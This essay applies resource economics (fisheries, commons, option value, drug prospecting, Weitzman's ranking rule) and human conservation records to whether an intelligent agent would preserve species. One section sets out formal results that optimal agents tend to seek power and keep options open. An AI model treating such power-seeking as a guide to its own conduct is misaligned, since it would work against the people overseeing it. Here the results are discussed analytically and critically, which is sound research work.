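A tonne of fish usually costs more to catch when fewer fish are left. Suppose the cost doubles each time the stock halves, and equals the sale price when 100 tonnes are left. Then nobody would fish the stock below 100 tonnes, because each further tonne would lose money.

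Leaving a fish in the lake now has another benefit, since it makes the others cheaper to catch. If a is the break-even stock of 100 tonnes, the yearly profit from keeping the stock at x is g(x − a)(1 − x/K), measured in tonnes of fish. The best stock then satisfies

g(1 − 2x/K + a/K) = d(1 − a/x).

The left-hand side is the yearly profit from leaving one more tonne, and the right-hand side is the yearly return from catching it and investing the profit. With g still at 5%, the owner would keep these percentages of K.

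| Discount rate | Catching is free | Cost rises as stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 3% | 20 | 34 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 0 | 16 |
| No regard for the future | 0 | 10 |

Under this assumption about costs, the owner never exterminates the fish. Sinn (1982) argued more generally, in reply to an earlier model, that with such costs even a species with very low growth potential should not become extinct.

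Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, tested the idea on two kinds of Pacific tuna, an Australian prawn and the orange roughy, a slow-growing, long-lived fish. In all four fisheries, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch. Once the stocks had recovered to the target, boats would need 20 to 30% less effort to catch about the same amount, according to the University of Washington, where Ray Hilborn works. Profits would turn negative long before the fish ran out. Including the orange roughy makes the study good evidence against Clark, because his result should apply most easily to a slow-growing species, but four fisheries can't show that extermination is never profitable.

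In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "not baseless". The dispute was largely about how quickly the cost of fishing rises as fish become scarce. Some small fish swim in dense schools, so a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools are left. If even the last fish is profitable to catch, an owner with a high enough discount rate does best by fishing the stock to extinction.

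Clark found that d is always high enough if it exceeds 2g. The return from a fish's growth is at most g. Leaving the fish in the water also lowers the cost of fishing, and this saving adds at most another g if each further tonne of fish lowers costs by less than the one before. If d is between g and 2g, the answer depends on the details of the costs.

In a comment on *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Grafton and colleagues said that we can't presume a private owner would exterminate a stock. They argued that even if the stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher, the most profitable stock may still be larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Their model makes the catch proportional to E^α x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the stock, so a low β describes fish that remain easy to find when they are rare. Munro and Sumaila, who had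 worked with Clark, report his answer that extermination never pays in this model if α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay. Grafton and colleagues estimated that the sum is exactly 1 for one of the fisheries they studied.

So an owner's reasons to stop before using up a species depend on how hard it is to find when it is rare. Schooling sardines are less safe than fish that scatter across a lake, and trees are less safe than either, because they don't move and a forest's owner can find the last one about as easily as the first.

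### Thresholds and starting points

Rising costs don't always protect a species that needs a minimum population to survive. Suppose the fish die out if the stock falls below 150 tonnes, and only 155 tonnes are left. Growth is so slow near the threshold that the lake would take 150 years to recover. Catching fish down to the break-even point of 100 tonnes would bring a profit worth about 11 tonnes today, after which the rest would die out. If the recovered lake would bring a profit of 10 tonnes a year, all those future profits would be worth only about 4 tonnes today at a discount rate of 3%, leaving aside small catches during the recovery. Cropper proved that extinction is the more profitable plan at any discount rate below the species' growth potential, however low, if the stock starts close enough to the threshold and it pays to catch some fish below it.

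A large starting stock can instead make it rational to preserve the species. The simple model assumes that the owner can sell any amount of fish without lowering the price. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the benefit doesn't rise in proportion to the catch. They found that even when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is the best plan only if the stock starts small. The same owner might therefore preserve the fish in a full lake but wipe them out if the lake were already depleted by overfishing.

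### A patient owner and the other species

A patient owner with no better investment keeps the species it harvests, but this does not amount to preserving diversity. Even at a discount rate of zero, the owner in the first example removes half the fish. The calculation also assigns no value to the lake's dragonflies unless the fish eat them.

A patient owner can even have more reason than an impatient one to eliminate other species. Suppose pike eat the fish the owner sells, and killing all the pike would raise K from 1,000 tonnes to 1,200. The largest sustainable catch would rise from 12.5 tonnes a year to 15. That gain lasts as long as the lake does, so it is worth more to a patient owner. For the same reason, a patient owner would be more willing to spend years replacing a slow-growing fish with a faster-growing one.

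A patient owner would also have reason to preserve some variety, because separate populations of the fish, like those of the Bristol Bay salmon, provide insurance. Pike might also turn out to prevent epidemics by removing sick fish. Extinction is irreversible, so an owner who expects to learn more about such benefits has a further reason to wait before eliminating a species. But these reasons apply only to variety that the owner might someday use.

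### Sharing a lake

Now suppose that the owner no longer has complete control and anyone on the island may fish in the lake. If a boat leaves a tonne of fish in the water, another boat can catch it the next morning. Even if ten boats leave that tonne alone and share its growth equally, the boat that left the fish gets a return of at most 0.5% a year instead of 5%. Everyone can see that the stock is shrinking, but each may still be right that holding back alone would achieve very little.

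Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning profit beyond the ordinary costs of boats and labour. If fishing the lake earns such a profit, more boats arrive until the profit is gone. With the costs above, that happens when the stock has fallen to 100 tonnes, and the boats together then catch 4.5 tonnes a year. A single patient owner would keep the stock at 550 tonnes, catch about 12.4 tonnes a year, and make a yearly profit worth about 10.1 tonnes of fish. The fishers as a group lose all of that profit, though none of them has made an error.

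The shared lake ends up in exactly the same condition as if it had a sole owner with no regard for the future. So if no one controls the lake, fishers can do as much damage as a completely impatient owner, even if every one of them is patient.

The fish then survive only if enough remain to sustain the population. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argued that when anyone may harvest a species, the conditions for extinction depend only on how its minimum viable population compares with the smallest population worth harvesting. In the lake, the fish would survive if they needed a population of at least 60 tonnes, but not if they needed 150. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, used similar reasoning to explain the loss of mammoths and other large herd animals, which were easy to hunt, valuable to kill, slow to breed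 and owned by nobody. This is an economic interpretation of a very old event, and a changing climate may also have contributed.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He imagined herders who share a pasture. Each one gets the full value of adding another cow but suffers only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, also titled *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons". In such a commons, he argued, a single person who isn't an "angel" is enough to start the process, because some of the others will stop holding back once they see they are losing out.

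### How users restrain themselves

Many shared resources are managed, often by the people who use them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for studying how they do it. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009), reports that people in experiments overharvest less when they can talk to one another, even though the usual game theory predicts that talk without enforcement should make no difference. It also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the assumption that governments always look after important resources better than users do.

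In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight principles that characterize long-lasting arrangements of this kind. The resource and the group of people entitled to use it have clear boundaries. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them. Monitors who answer to the users, or are users themselves, check on the resource and people's behaviour. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders. Users have cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government accepts their right to organize. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small local groups work within larger ones.

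These conditions change each user's incentives. Suppose ten boats agree to keep the lake at 550 tonnes, which gives each a profit worth about 1 tonne a year. One boat could cheat and take an extra 3 tonnes at once, but the others would notice and the agreement would collapse permanently. At a discount rate of 3%, the cheat would lose future profits worth about 33 tonnes today, far more than it gained. At 50%, those profits are worth only 2 tonnes, so cheating is more profitable. If nobody is watching the lake, even a patient fisher may expect to get away with it. Patience and control thus depend on each other, because users who value the future find it easier to keep an agreement, and users who trust the agreement have a future catch to value.

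Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 studies and found them well supported. They also proposed splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource. This is good evidence that Hardin's outcome isn't inevitable. It doesn't show how often users succeed, because the review tested which conditions go with success rather than counting successes in a random sample of lakes and forests.

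In *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, Copeland and Taylor (2009) describe "Hardin economies", where restraint is least likely. These have many people with access to the resource, short life spans, slow-growing resources, and governments with little power to punish offenders. Short lives matter for the same reason as the risk of losing the lake, because people who may not be there for later catches have less to gain from waiting. Ostrom's principles are also much easier to apply to a lake, where ten neighbours can watch one another's boats from the shore, than to tuna that swim through several countries' waters and the open ocean.

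## Is there reason to keep species that have no known use?

A species that is of no use to an agent today may turn out to be valuable later, and extinction is permanent. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much weight this deserves. They assumed only that the agent wants the highest average return, not that it loves nature or fears risk.

Suppose someone owns the island's forest outright and could clear it for farmland. A shrub with no known use grows only in that forest.

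### Waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an agent has an extra reason to delay an irreversible act if it expects to learn more first. The economist Claude Henry made the same argument that year. This reason is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying. It exists only if the agent is uncertain, the act is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn.

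Suppose clearing the forest yields 5 in each of two periods. In the second period, the owner learns whether the shrub is worth 40 (a 20% chance) or nothing.

| Plan | Shrub is valuable (20%) | Shrub is worthless (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the forest for good | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 40 | 5 | 12 |

An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would compare the first two plans and clear the forest. Learning raises the value of leaving the forest standing in the first period from 8 to 12, so the quasi-option value is 4. The whole gain comes from the case where the shrub is worthless, because an owner who has waited can still clear the forest and collect 5.

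A positive quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If clearing yields 7 a period, clearing now brings 14 and waiting brings 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 7 = 13.6. The quasi-option value has risen to 5.6, but the owner should still clear. With these odds, waiting is better if clearing yields less than about 6.7 a period. With no prospect of learning, the owner should keep the forest only if clearing yields less than 4 a period.

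The speed of learning also matters. If there were three periods and the news came only in the third, clearing now would bring 15 and waiting would still bring 12. An agent that learns quickly therefore has more reason to wait, but it also stops waiting sooner, and in the example there is an 80% chance that it then clears the forest.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". If the owner has to pay for a survey of the forest, the survey is worth at most 2, because it raises the value of the best available plan from 10 to 12. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, therefore treats quasi-option value and the value of information as separate quantities. If the owner can find out what grows in the forest only by cutting into it, learning is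 a reason to start cutting.

Hanemann also found that some standard conclusions need changing when an agent can develop part of the land. Suppose the shrub could survive on a tenth of the forest. The owner could clear the other nine tenths now, for 4.5 a period, and decide about the last tenth later. That plan is worth 9 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 17.4, compared with 12 for leaving the whole forest standing. The shrub's possible value is then a reason to keep a small reserve. It supports keeping the whole forest only if the shrub needs all of it, or if the forest has so many obscure species that no small reserve could hold them all.

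Waiting can also remove options. If a buyer for the farmland will come only once, an owner who waits loses the chance to clear the land at a profit, and waiting is worth only 8.

### What one more species is worth to drug research

The shrub's 20% chance of being worth 40 is invented. The real numbers economists have argued about most are for medicines. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a 1997 article by the economist David Simpson in the magazine *Resources*, reports that nearly 25% of prescription medicines in the United States contain active ingredients derived from plants. The rosy periwinkle of Madagascar, for example, supplies treatments for leukaemia.

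Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked what the "marginal species" is worth, meaning one more species when researchers can already test all the others. They concluded that even an upper bound on this value is modest. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting and biodiversity conservation*, write the value for a single search as

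(pR − c)(1 − p)^N.

Here p is the chance that a species yields the drug, R is the payoff from finding it, c is the cost of a test, and N is the number of species. The first factor is the expected profit from testing the extra species, and the second is the chance that researchers will need to test it because no other species yielded the drug.

Simpson and colleagues used a payoff of $450 million, a cost of $3,600 and 250,000 species. With those figures, an extra species is worth little whatever its chance of success.

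| Chance of success per species | Expected profit from a test | Chance that all the others fail | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | $0 | 14% | $0 |
| 1 in 83,000 | $1,800 | 5% | $90 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $5,400 | 0.7% | $36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $41,400 | almost zero | almost $0 |

An extra species probably adds little value if useful compounds are rare, because it probably doesn't have one, or if they are common, because another species probably has the same one. Tea and coffee, for example, both contain caffeine. Simpson and colleagues assumed that each species has roughly a 1 in 83,000 chance of containing a useful compound, which gives the extra species its highest value.

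The $90 is for one search. With about 10.5 searches a year forever and a 10% discount rate, the species is worth about $9,400. Western Ecuador, the richest area considered, had nearly nine endemic plant species (ones found nowhere else) per thousand hectares. But losing a small fraction of the habitat eliminates a smaller fraction of the species, so each additional hectare preserves only about a quarter of the average number of species per hectare. That makes a hectare worth about $21.

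On the same assumptions, all 250,000 species together would be worth about $15 billion. That averages $60,000 each, more than six times the value of the marginal species. An agent might therefore go to great lengths to avoid losing all wild plants while doing almost nothing to save any particular species. If it decides about each species separately and never adds up the losses, it could gradually deplete the whole collection. The marginal value would rise as species disappeared, but by then the agent might already have lost a great deal.

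### Searching with clues

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches through plants and animals at random. Frogs, for example, have no hard shell and defend themselves with toxins, which makes them promising places to look for drugs. Researchers found one anti-coagulant after screening the venom of only 70 snake species. Other researchers start with plants that traditional healers use.

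A promising species can be valuable even when the supply of unpromising ones is unlimited, because it may save a long search. Suppose each ordinary plant costs $1,000 to test and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding a drug, so that finding the drug costs $1 million on average. Suppose also that a plant healers use has a 1 in 100 chance. Testing it first costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of saving $1 million, so access to it is worth $9,000.

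This calculation depends on the cost of testing but not on the price of the drug, provided that price is high enough to justify the search. If a test cost $100 instead of $1,000, the healers' plant would be worth only $900. Rausser and Small proved that cheaper testing lowers the value of every promising species when there are plenty of others to test. A hint about where to look is therefore worth less to an agent that is very good at testing.

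In a simulation covering 18 areas with many endemic plants, Rausser and Small estimated that the best land was worth about $9,000 per hectare for drug research. That was more than 400 times the earlier figure and enough to pay for conservation in some areas, though they warned that it wasn't a rigorous estimate for any actual place.

Costello and Ward traced the difference between $21 and $9,177, the exact figures for western Ecuador, by changing the assumptions one at a time. Each change multiplied the value by roughly the following amount.

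| Change from the first study to the second | Multiplies the value by |
|---|---|
| Count only the 39,605 plant species in the 18 areas, instead of 250,000 worldwide | 12.5 |
| Treat the number of species as proportional to the area of land | 4 |
| Run about 26 searches a year instead of 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Test each species for $914 instead of $3,600 | 2.5 |
| Discount slightly differently, because of a coding error | 1.1 |
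| Allow some areas to be more promising than others | 1.2 |
| Search the most promising areas first | 1.04 |

Searching in the best order was supposed to explain the high estimate, but it accounted for only about 4% of it. Western Ecuador was still valued at $8,455 per hectare with the worst search order. Rausser and Small's theory of saved search costs applies best when there are so many species that someone will almost certainly find the drug eventually, but 63% of searches in their simulation failed. Most of the value came from the chance that a hectare held the only source of a drug, so the estimate depended heavily on leaving out all the plants elsewhere in the world.

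The assumption about area also matters. If a forest shrinks by 10%, the first study's formula predicts a loss of about 2.6% of its species, because most of them also live in the remaining 90%. The second study's assumption implies a loss of 10%.

Costello and Ward then collected published estimates for each number. On average, they valued the richest land at $1.23 per hectare. The most favourable combination of assumptions gave about $300. When they assumed that some species were much more promising than others and that researchers tested those first, the average rose to $14. Knowing which species are promising therefore raises the land's value, but not enough to pay for much conservation.

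These estimates are good evidence that drug companies won't save many forests for drug leads. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because a company counts only its own revenue. If a drug were worth ten times as much to the agent as to the company, the first study's $21 would become about $580. The estimates also leave out every use other than medicines, including uses nobody has thought of.

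Species would become more valuable for drug research if they became scarce. Costello and Ward calculated that if only 62,500 plant species survived a mass extinction, the average value for the richest land would reach $700 per hectare. An agent that kept species only for drug research might therefore make little effort to protect them until most were extinct.

### Which species to save first

An agent with a limited budget also has to choose among species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah deciding which animals to take when the ark is too small for all of them. His rule gives each species a priority of

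R = (D + U) × ΔP / C.

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) defines D as how distinct the species is, for example how long ago it shared an ancestor with its nearest relative. U is its usefulness or appeal apart from its contribution to diversity. ΔP is how much a protection project would raise its chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. R, which earlier stood for the payoff from a drug, is now the species' rank. The agent starts with the highest R and works down the list until the money runs out.

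Here is how the rule might rank three species on the island.

| Species | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard with no close relatives | 30 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fruit bat that pollinates crops | 5 | 15 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Warbler with many close relatives | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |

The lizard ranks first even though it has no known use. R is zero for a species that is certain to survive without help, and for one that nobody can help, however remarkable it is.

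The lizard's rank depends on why the agent values distinctness. In an earlier paper, *What to Preserve*, Weitzman separated diversity from other reasons for saving an animal. The whooping crane's majesty, for example, is a direct benefit and belongs in U, while D measures how different the crane is from everything else. An agent that values difference for its own sake has reason to count D. An agent that values species only as means could still count D as a rough measure of what only that species might offer, such as genes found nowhere else. If that agent doubts it will ever use those genes, it should set D close to zero, which puts the lizard at the bottom of the list.

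The rule also implies that the agent shouldn't spread its money thinly. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) explains that the best plan gives full protection to some species, partial protection to at most one, and none to the rest. This assumes that each extra percentage point of survival probability costs the same. Evidence on threatened Australian birds suggests that each point costs more as a species gets closer to safety, in which case it may be better to protect more species partially.

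Courtois and colleagues' main criticism is that the rule ignores how species affect one another, which makes it better suited to choosing animals for a zoo than to managing a forest. Suppose a hawk has a D + U of 10 and the vole it eats has 9, and both are equally cheap to protect. Weitzman's rule puts the hawk first. But suppose each percentage point of extra survival for the vole adds half a point for the hawk, while each extra point for the hawk takes a fifth of a point from the vole. Protecting the vole then scores 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 14, and protecting the hawk scores 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 8.2. (Both scores leave out the same multiplier for feedback between the two species, which doesn't affect their order.)

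The same correction can raise the priority of a species with no known use if a useful species depends on it. It can also give a species a negative score if the species harms others that matter more.

### Do agents tend to keep their options open?

An agent can put off clearing a forest, but it can't bring back a species that the clearing drives extinct. This suggests a broader argument that agents in general will tend to preserve species, because keeping more options available usually helps an agent get what it wants, whatever that is.

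Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They considered an agent that moves between states of the world and always chooses the best plan for its goal, where a goal gives each state a score. They asked which choice would be best under most ways of assigning the scores.

Suppose the forest's owner must either clear it for farmland now or give up on farming. Leaving the forest allows the owner to choose later between harvesting the shrub and keeping a hunting ground. If a goal scores farmland highest, swapping the scores of farmland and the shrub harvest produces a goal for which leaving the forest is best. Every goal that favours clearing therefore has a partner that favours leaving the forest, but the reverse isn't true. Farmland comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes.

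An agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals. As Thorstad states the theorem, if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power on most assignments of scores, whatever the agent's discount rate.

The tendency gets stronger as the difference in options grows. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound from at least half of the assignments to at least three quarters in an example where one choice leads to a dead end and the others lead to three more outcomes. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

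### When clearing the forest opens more options

The same mathematics can favour clearing. Suppose timber cut this year could become a mill, a bridge, a ship or any of five other things by next year, while the standing forest could provide only the shrub harvest or the hunting ground in that time. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one the owner wants most, clearing is best in 80% of cases, because it makes eight of the ten possible.

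One objection is that the owner could leave the forest now and still build the ship later. This works for an agent that, in the theory, cares only about its average score over an unlimited future. It loses nothing by starting a year late, so it would never need to clear the forest just to keep its options open. But it would eventually choose one of the ten outcomes, and the forest survives in only two of them. For an agent that cares when things happen, a ship next year and a ship in two years are different outcomes. Resources can also be used to get more resources, so the first year's timber might lead to options that the standing forest never could.

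The number of options depends partly on how someone describes them. Clearing a forest for farmland opens one option if farmland counts as a single outcome, but three if wheat, barley and beans count separately. A forest with a thousand species might likewise offer one option or a thousand. The theorem also requires one set of futures to contain a copy of the other, and the futures of a real forest and a real field rarely meet that condition exactly. Finally, the theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the scores, including ones that no actual farmer would have.

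These results are mainly useful to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants, since the agent usually does know. A farmer who will only ever want hay has no reason to preserve the option of harvesting the shrub, even if most possible goals would favour keeping it. Quasi-option value, by contrast, gives the agent itself a reason to wait when it is uncertain about the facts.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

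In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow is more sceptical that agents with different goals would pursue the same means. Like Tarsney, he treats an agent's unknown desires as a random draw that favours no outcome, so knowing how much the agent likes one possible world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. He also allows the agent to care about how it reaches an outcome. For example, it might prefer farmland to forest but hate cutting down trees.

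If an agent with random desires faces a single choice between clearing a forest and keeping it, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is true however useful the forest is to people, because as many possible desires favour clearing it as keeping it.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, if it has at least three options and its desires follow a bell curve. Suppose it can plant wheat, plant beans or let the forest grow wild. Each crop has one certain result, while the wild forest could develop in four equally likely ways. The forest's average appeal varies half as much as each crop's, because very good and very bad results partly cancel out. The agent then has about a 28% chance of liking the wild forest best, and a 36% chance for each crop. If wild nature is harder to predict than farmland, such an agent is slightly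 biased against wild nature.

He also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which is closer to Turner's result. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. There is only a one in five chance that the first day's prize is the one it wants most, so it will probably wait. The bias also appears if the agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, because four of the five plans begin with waiting. If keeping a forest lets the agent choose again tomorrow and clearing it does not, keeping the forest has the same advantage as waiting.

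But the option that leaves more choices for later can be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Since playing can lead to many more decisions, an agent with random desires that commits to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Such an agent might also repeatedly set fire to part of a forest, if each fire that didn't destroy everything gave it new decisions to make.

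Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, so his results don't support a presumption that agents would clear the forest either. The biases he finds may also be weak. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Likewise, an agent might be more likely to keep a forest than to do any other particular thing with it, but still be unlikely to keep it.

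## Is the human wish to preserve nature a product of intelligence?

Both sides of the debate cite humans because they are the only known highly intelligent agents that depend on an ecosystem. Human desires are not a random sample of possible desires, and we can observe how people act on them. What human behavior implies for a machine depends on whether people protect nature because they are intelligent or because of tastes that happen to be human.

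### Protection has grown with knowledge and wealth

People who hunted mammoths had no way of knowing how many were left. People today count whales, breed rare antelopes in captivity and set land aside for wildlife. In 2022, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and ocean by 2030, according to the UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026). If societies protect more of nature as they learn more, an agent that knew far more than people might protect even more.

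Some of this protection has worked. The sei whale had about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s and has about 45,000 now, according to Infobae's *Los moluscos de agua dulce en peligro* (2026). Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, attributes the increase to international protection. Poachers had wiped out the wild population of the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the 1970s, but after a captive breeding programme more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja* (2026).

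Knowledge and money do seem to help conservation. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* argues that, other things being equal, species are less likely to survive in places that lack scientific knowledge, resources and effective conservation methods.

But greater capability has also made people better at destroying species. The sei whale needed rescuing because whalers killed it in huge numbers during the twentieth century, and its population is still 50 to 70% below its 1956 level. People used their growing knowledge to build factory ships as well as to survey whale populations, so this history doesn't show whether a still more capable agent would preserve species.

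The human brain has hardly changed since people hunted mammoths, so individual intelligence can't explain why conservation spread so recently. Humanity as a whole has become better at predicting and planning, which is closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence. But as people grow richer and better informed, they also buy more of whatever they already like. Their higher spending on dogs, for instance, doesn't show that any intelligent agent would keep a dog. The spread of conservation may not show that any intelligent agent would preserve nature, either.

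The whale's recovery also suggests that protection is easiest when it costs little. The population tripled in 50 years, or about 2.2% growth a year, so a whaling company that could earn 5% elsewhere would have had little financial reason to let the whales multiply. But by the late 1970s, when the hunting ban came, cheaper oils had replaced whale oil for most purposes, so even a weak wish to save whales could be enough to protect them.

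### Extinction risk

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. According to Infobae, 50,633 of more than 180,000 assessed species were threatened in the December 2026 update, or about 28%. The share was also about 28% in July, when over 49,500 of 175,909 assessed species were threatened. The increase of roughly a thousand is about what one would expect from assessing several thousand more species, so it isn't evidence that nature got worse in those five months.

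The share of species that are threatened is uncertain. ABC Color reports that 20,037 of the species on the July list had too little data for a proper assessment. If all of them are in danger, the threatened share rises to about 40%. The list also covers only a minority of the world's species, and the ones people have studied may not be typical.

Changes over time are more informative. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* estimates that 61% of bird species have declining populations, up from 44% in 2016, although only 11.5% are threatened so far. The UK government puts the current extinction rate at tens to hundreds of times the average of the past 10 million years. It also reports that monitored wildlife populations shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020. That figure comes from an index that averages proportional changes, so it doesn't mean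 that 73% of wild animals have gone. If a population of a million held steady while a population of a thousand fell to 73, the index would also fall by 73%.

Protected areas have spread during this decline, but often in the wrong places. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that 91% of threatened species have too little of their habitat within protected areas. For 58% of threatened land species, conservation work was absent or notably insufficient, though some work may be missing from the databases. Where people acted, a species' status seldom improved substantially.

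None of this proves that the wish to protect nature is weak or shrinking. Without protection, the losses might have been much worse. In the page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the many cases where conservation loses to another goal. They allow that this may only reflect limited technology, and that people with better tools might be able to have both. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues, by contrast, that the world's economic and intellectual resources are already more than adequate to conserve all threatened species, but that people may lack the will to spend them.

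### Knowing about dependence and depleting anyway

A shortage of knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, because some of the people in charge understand the problem well. In its January 2026 security assessment, the UK government judged with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, meaning a loss of function beyond repair. It saw a "realistic possibility" (about a 40 to 50% chance in British intelligence reports) that coral reefs in South East Asia and northern forests will start to collapse from 2030, though it had low confidence in these dates. People have cleared about 17% of the Amazon rainforest, and the government considers collapse likely once 20 to 25% is cleared, when combined with rising temperatures and forest fires.

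The assessment nearly makes the dependence argument for one country. It describes nature as a foundation of national security and values the services of British ecosystems at £87 billion in 2022, about 3% of the economy. It also judges that protecting and restoring ecosystems is easier, cheaper and more reliable than developing new food technologies. The planners therefore accept that the country needs its ecosystems and that substitutes are expensive, yet they expect the degradation to continue to 2050 and beyond without large-scale intervention. Food production is the largest cause of biodiversity loss on land, and the UK imports 40% of its food.

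One part of a government can understand a danger without the whole government acting on it. The assessment was due in October 2025, but according to *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the prime minister's office reportedly delayed it before the government released it quietly.

The assessment is limited as evidence about ecology, since the government describes it as a reasonable worst case for planning and not as a scientific report. It is much better evidence about planners, and it shows that they care mainly about what ecosystems do. 81 experts each voted for five features of concern to decide which ecosystems mattered most. The scale of the damage from a collapse got 70 votes. Intactness, which measures how many of a place's original species remain and how abundant they are, came fifth with 29.

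### Which species people pay to save

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on which parts of nature people choose to protect. They think people prefer to keep the parts that appeal to their other values, such as beauty and interest. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public attention.

We can test this by looking at how people spend conservation money. An agent that wanted as much variety as possible would put most of its money into threatened species, especially those with few close relatives, as in Weitzman's rule. An agent that wanted only working ecosystems would fund the species that keep them working, such as the common wild bees that pollinate crops. An agent with the tastes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would favour large, attractive animals whether or not they were useful or rare.

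Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 14,600 conservation projects spanning 25 years for *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*. Vertebrates, a small minority of known species, received 83% of the money, according to *The bias in saving nature* (2025), a summary of the research. Among vertebrates, nearly all the support went to mammals and birds. Amphibians, the most threatened vertebrate group, got 2.5% of recent funding, and their share was falling. Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while almost 30% of the funds went to species that were not threatened.

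This pattern fits human taste much better than the other two explanations. Freshwater mussels, for example, filter algae and bacteria out of the water, and a specialist quoted by Infobae said people call them the "livers of the rivers". Of the 5,586 freshwater mollusc species in the first global assessment of the group, 44% are at risk and 4% are already extinct. An agent that cared about clean rivers or the number of species would have good reason to spend heavily on mussels.

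The funding bias toward large animals has some innocent explanations. Saving tigers usually means saving their forest, which also protects the beetles there, and large animals may cost more to protect. Donors might also give nothing to a project that doesn't feature a popular animal such as the panda. But 53% of the funding went to projects that protected a single species, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Most conservation funds go to large vertebrates at expense of neglected species*, so much of the money wasn't aimed at whole ecological communities. Expert advice doesn't always correct the bias, either. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites research by Bellon on threatened species in the United States, which found that a species' popularity online affected its federal funding more than the government's own priority ranking did.

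People can notice this bias and object to it. Guénard has called for governments to take a more rigorous and scientific approach, and anyone he persuades will care about a wider range of species than before. This somewhat supports the idea that reflection widens concern for nature. But the argument works on people who already think that species matter. Someone who cared only about pandas could accept all the figures and keep giving to pandas.

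### Species that people try to eliminate

People sometimes deliberately eradicate a form of life. In 2011, international agencies declared the world free of rinderpest, a virus that had killed enormous numbers of cattle. People celebrated, and very few mourned the virus. A virus is an easy case compared with screwworms or mosquitoes, because many people don't count viruses as alive.

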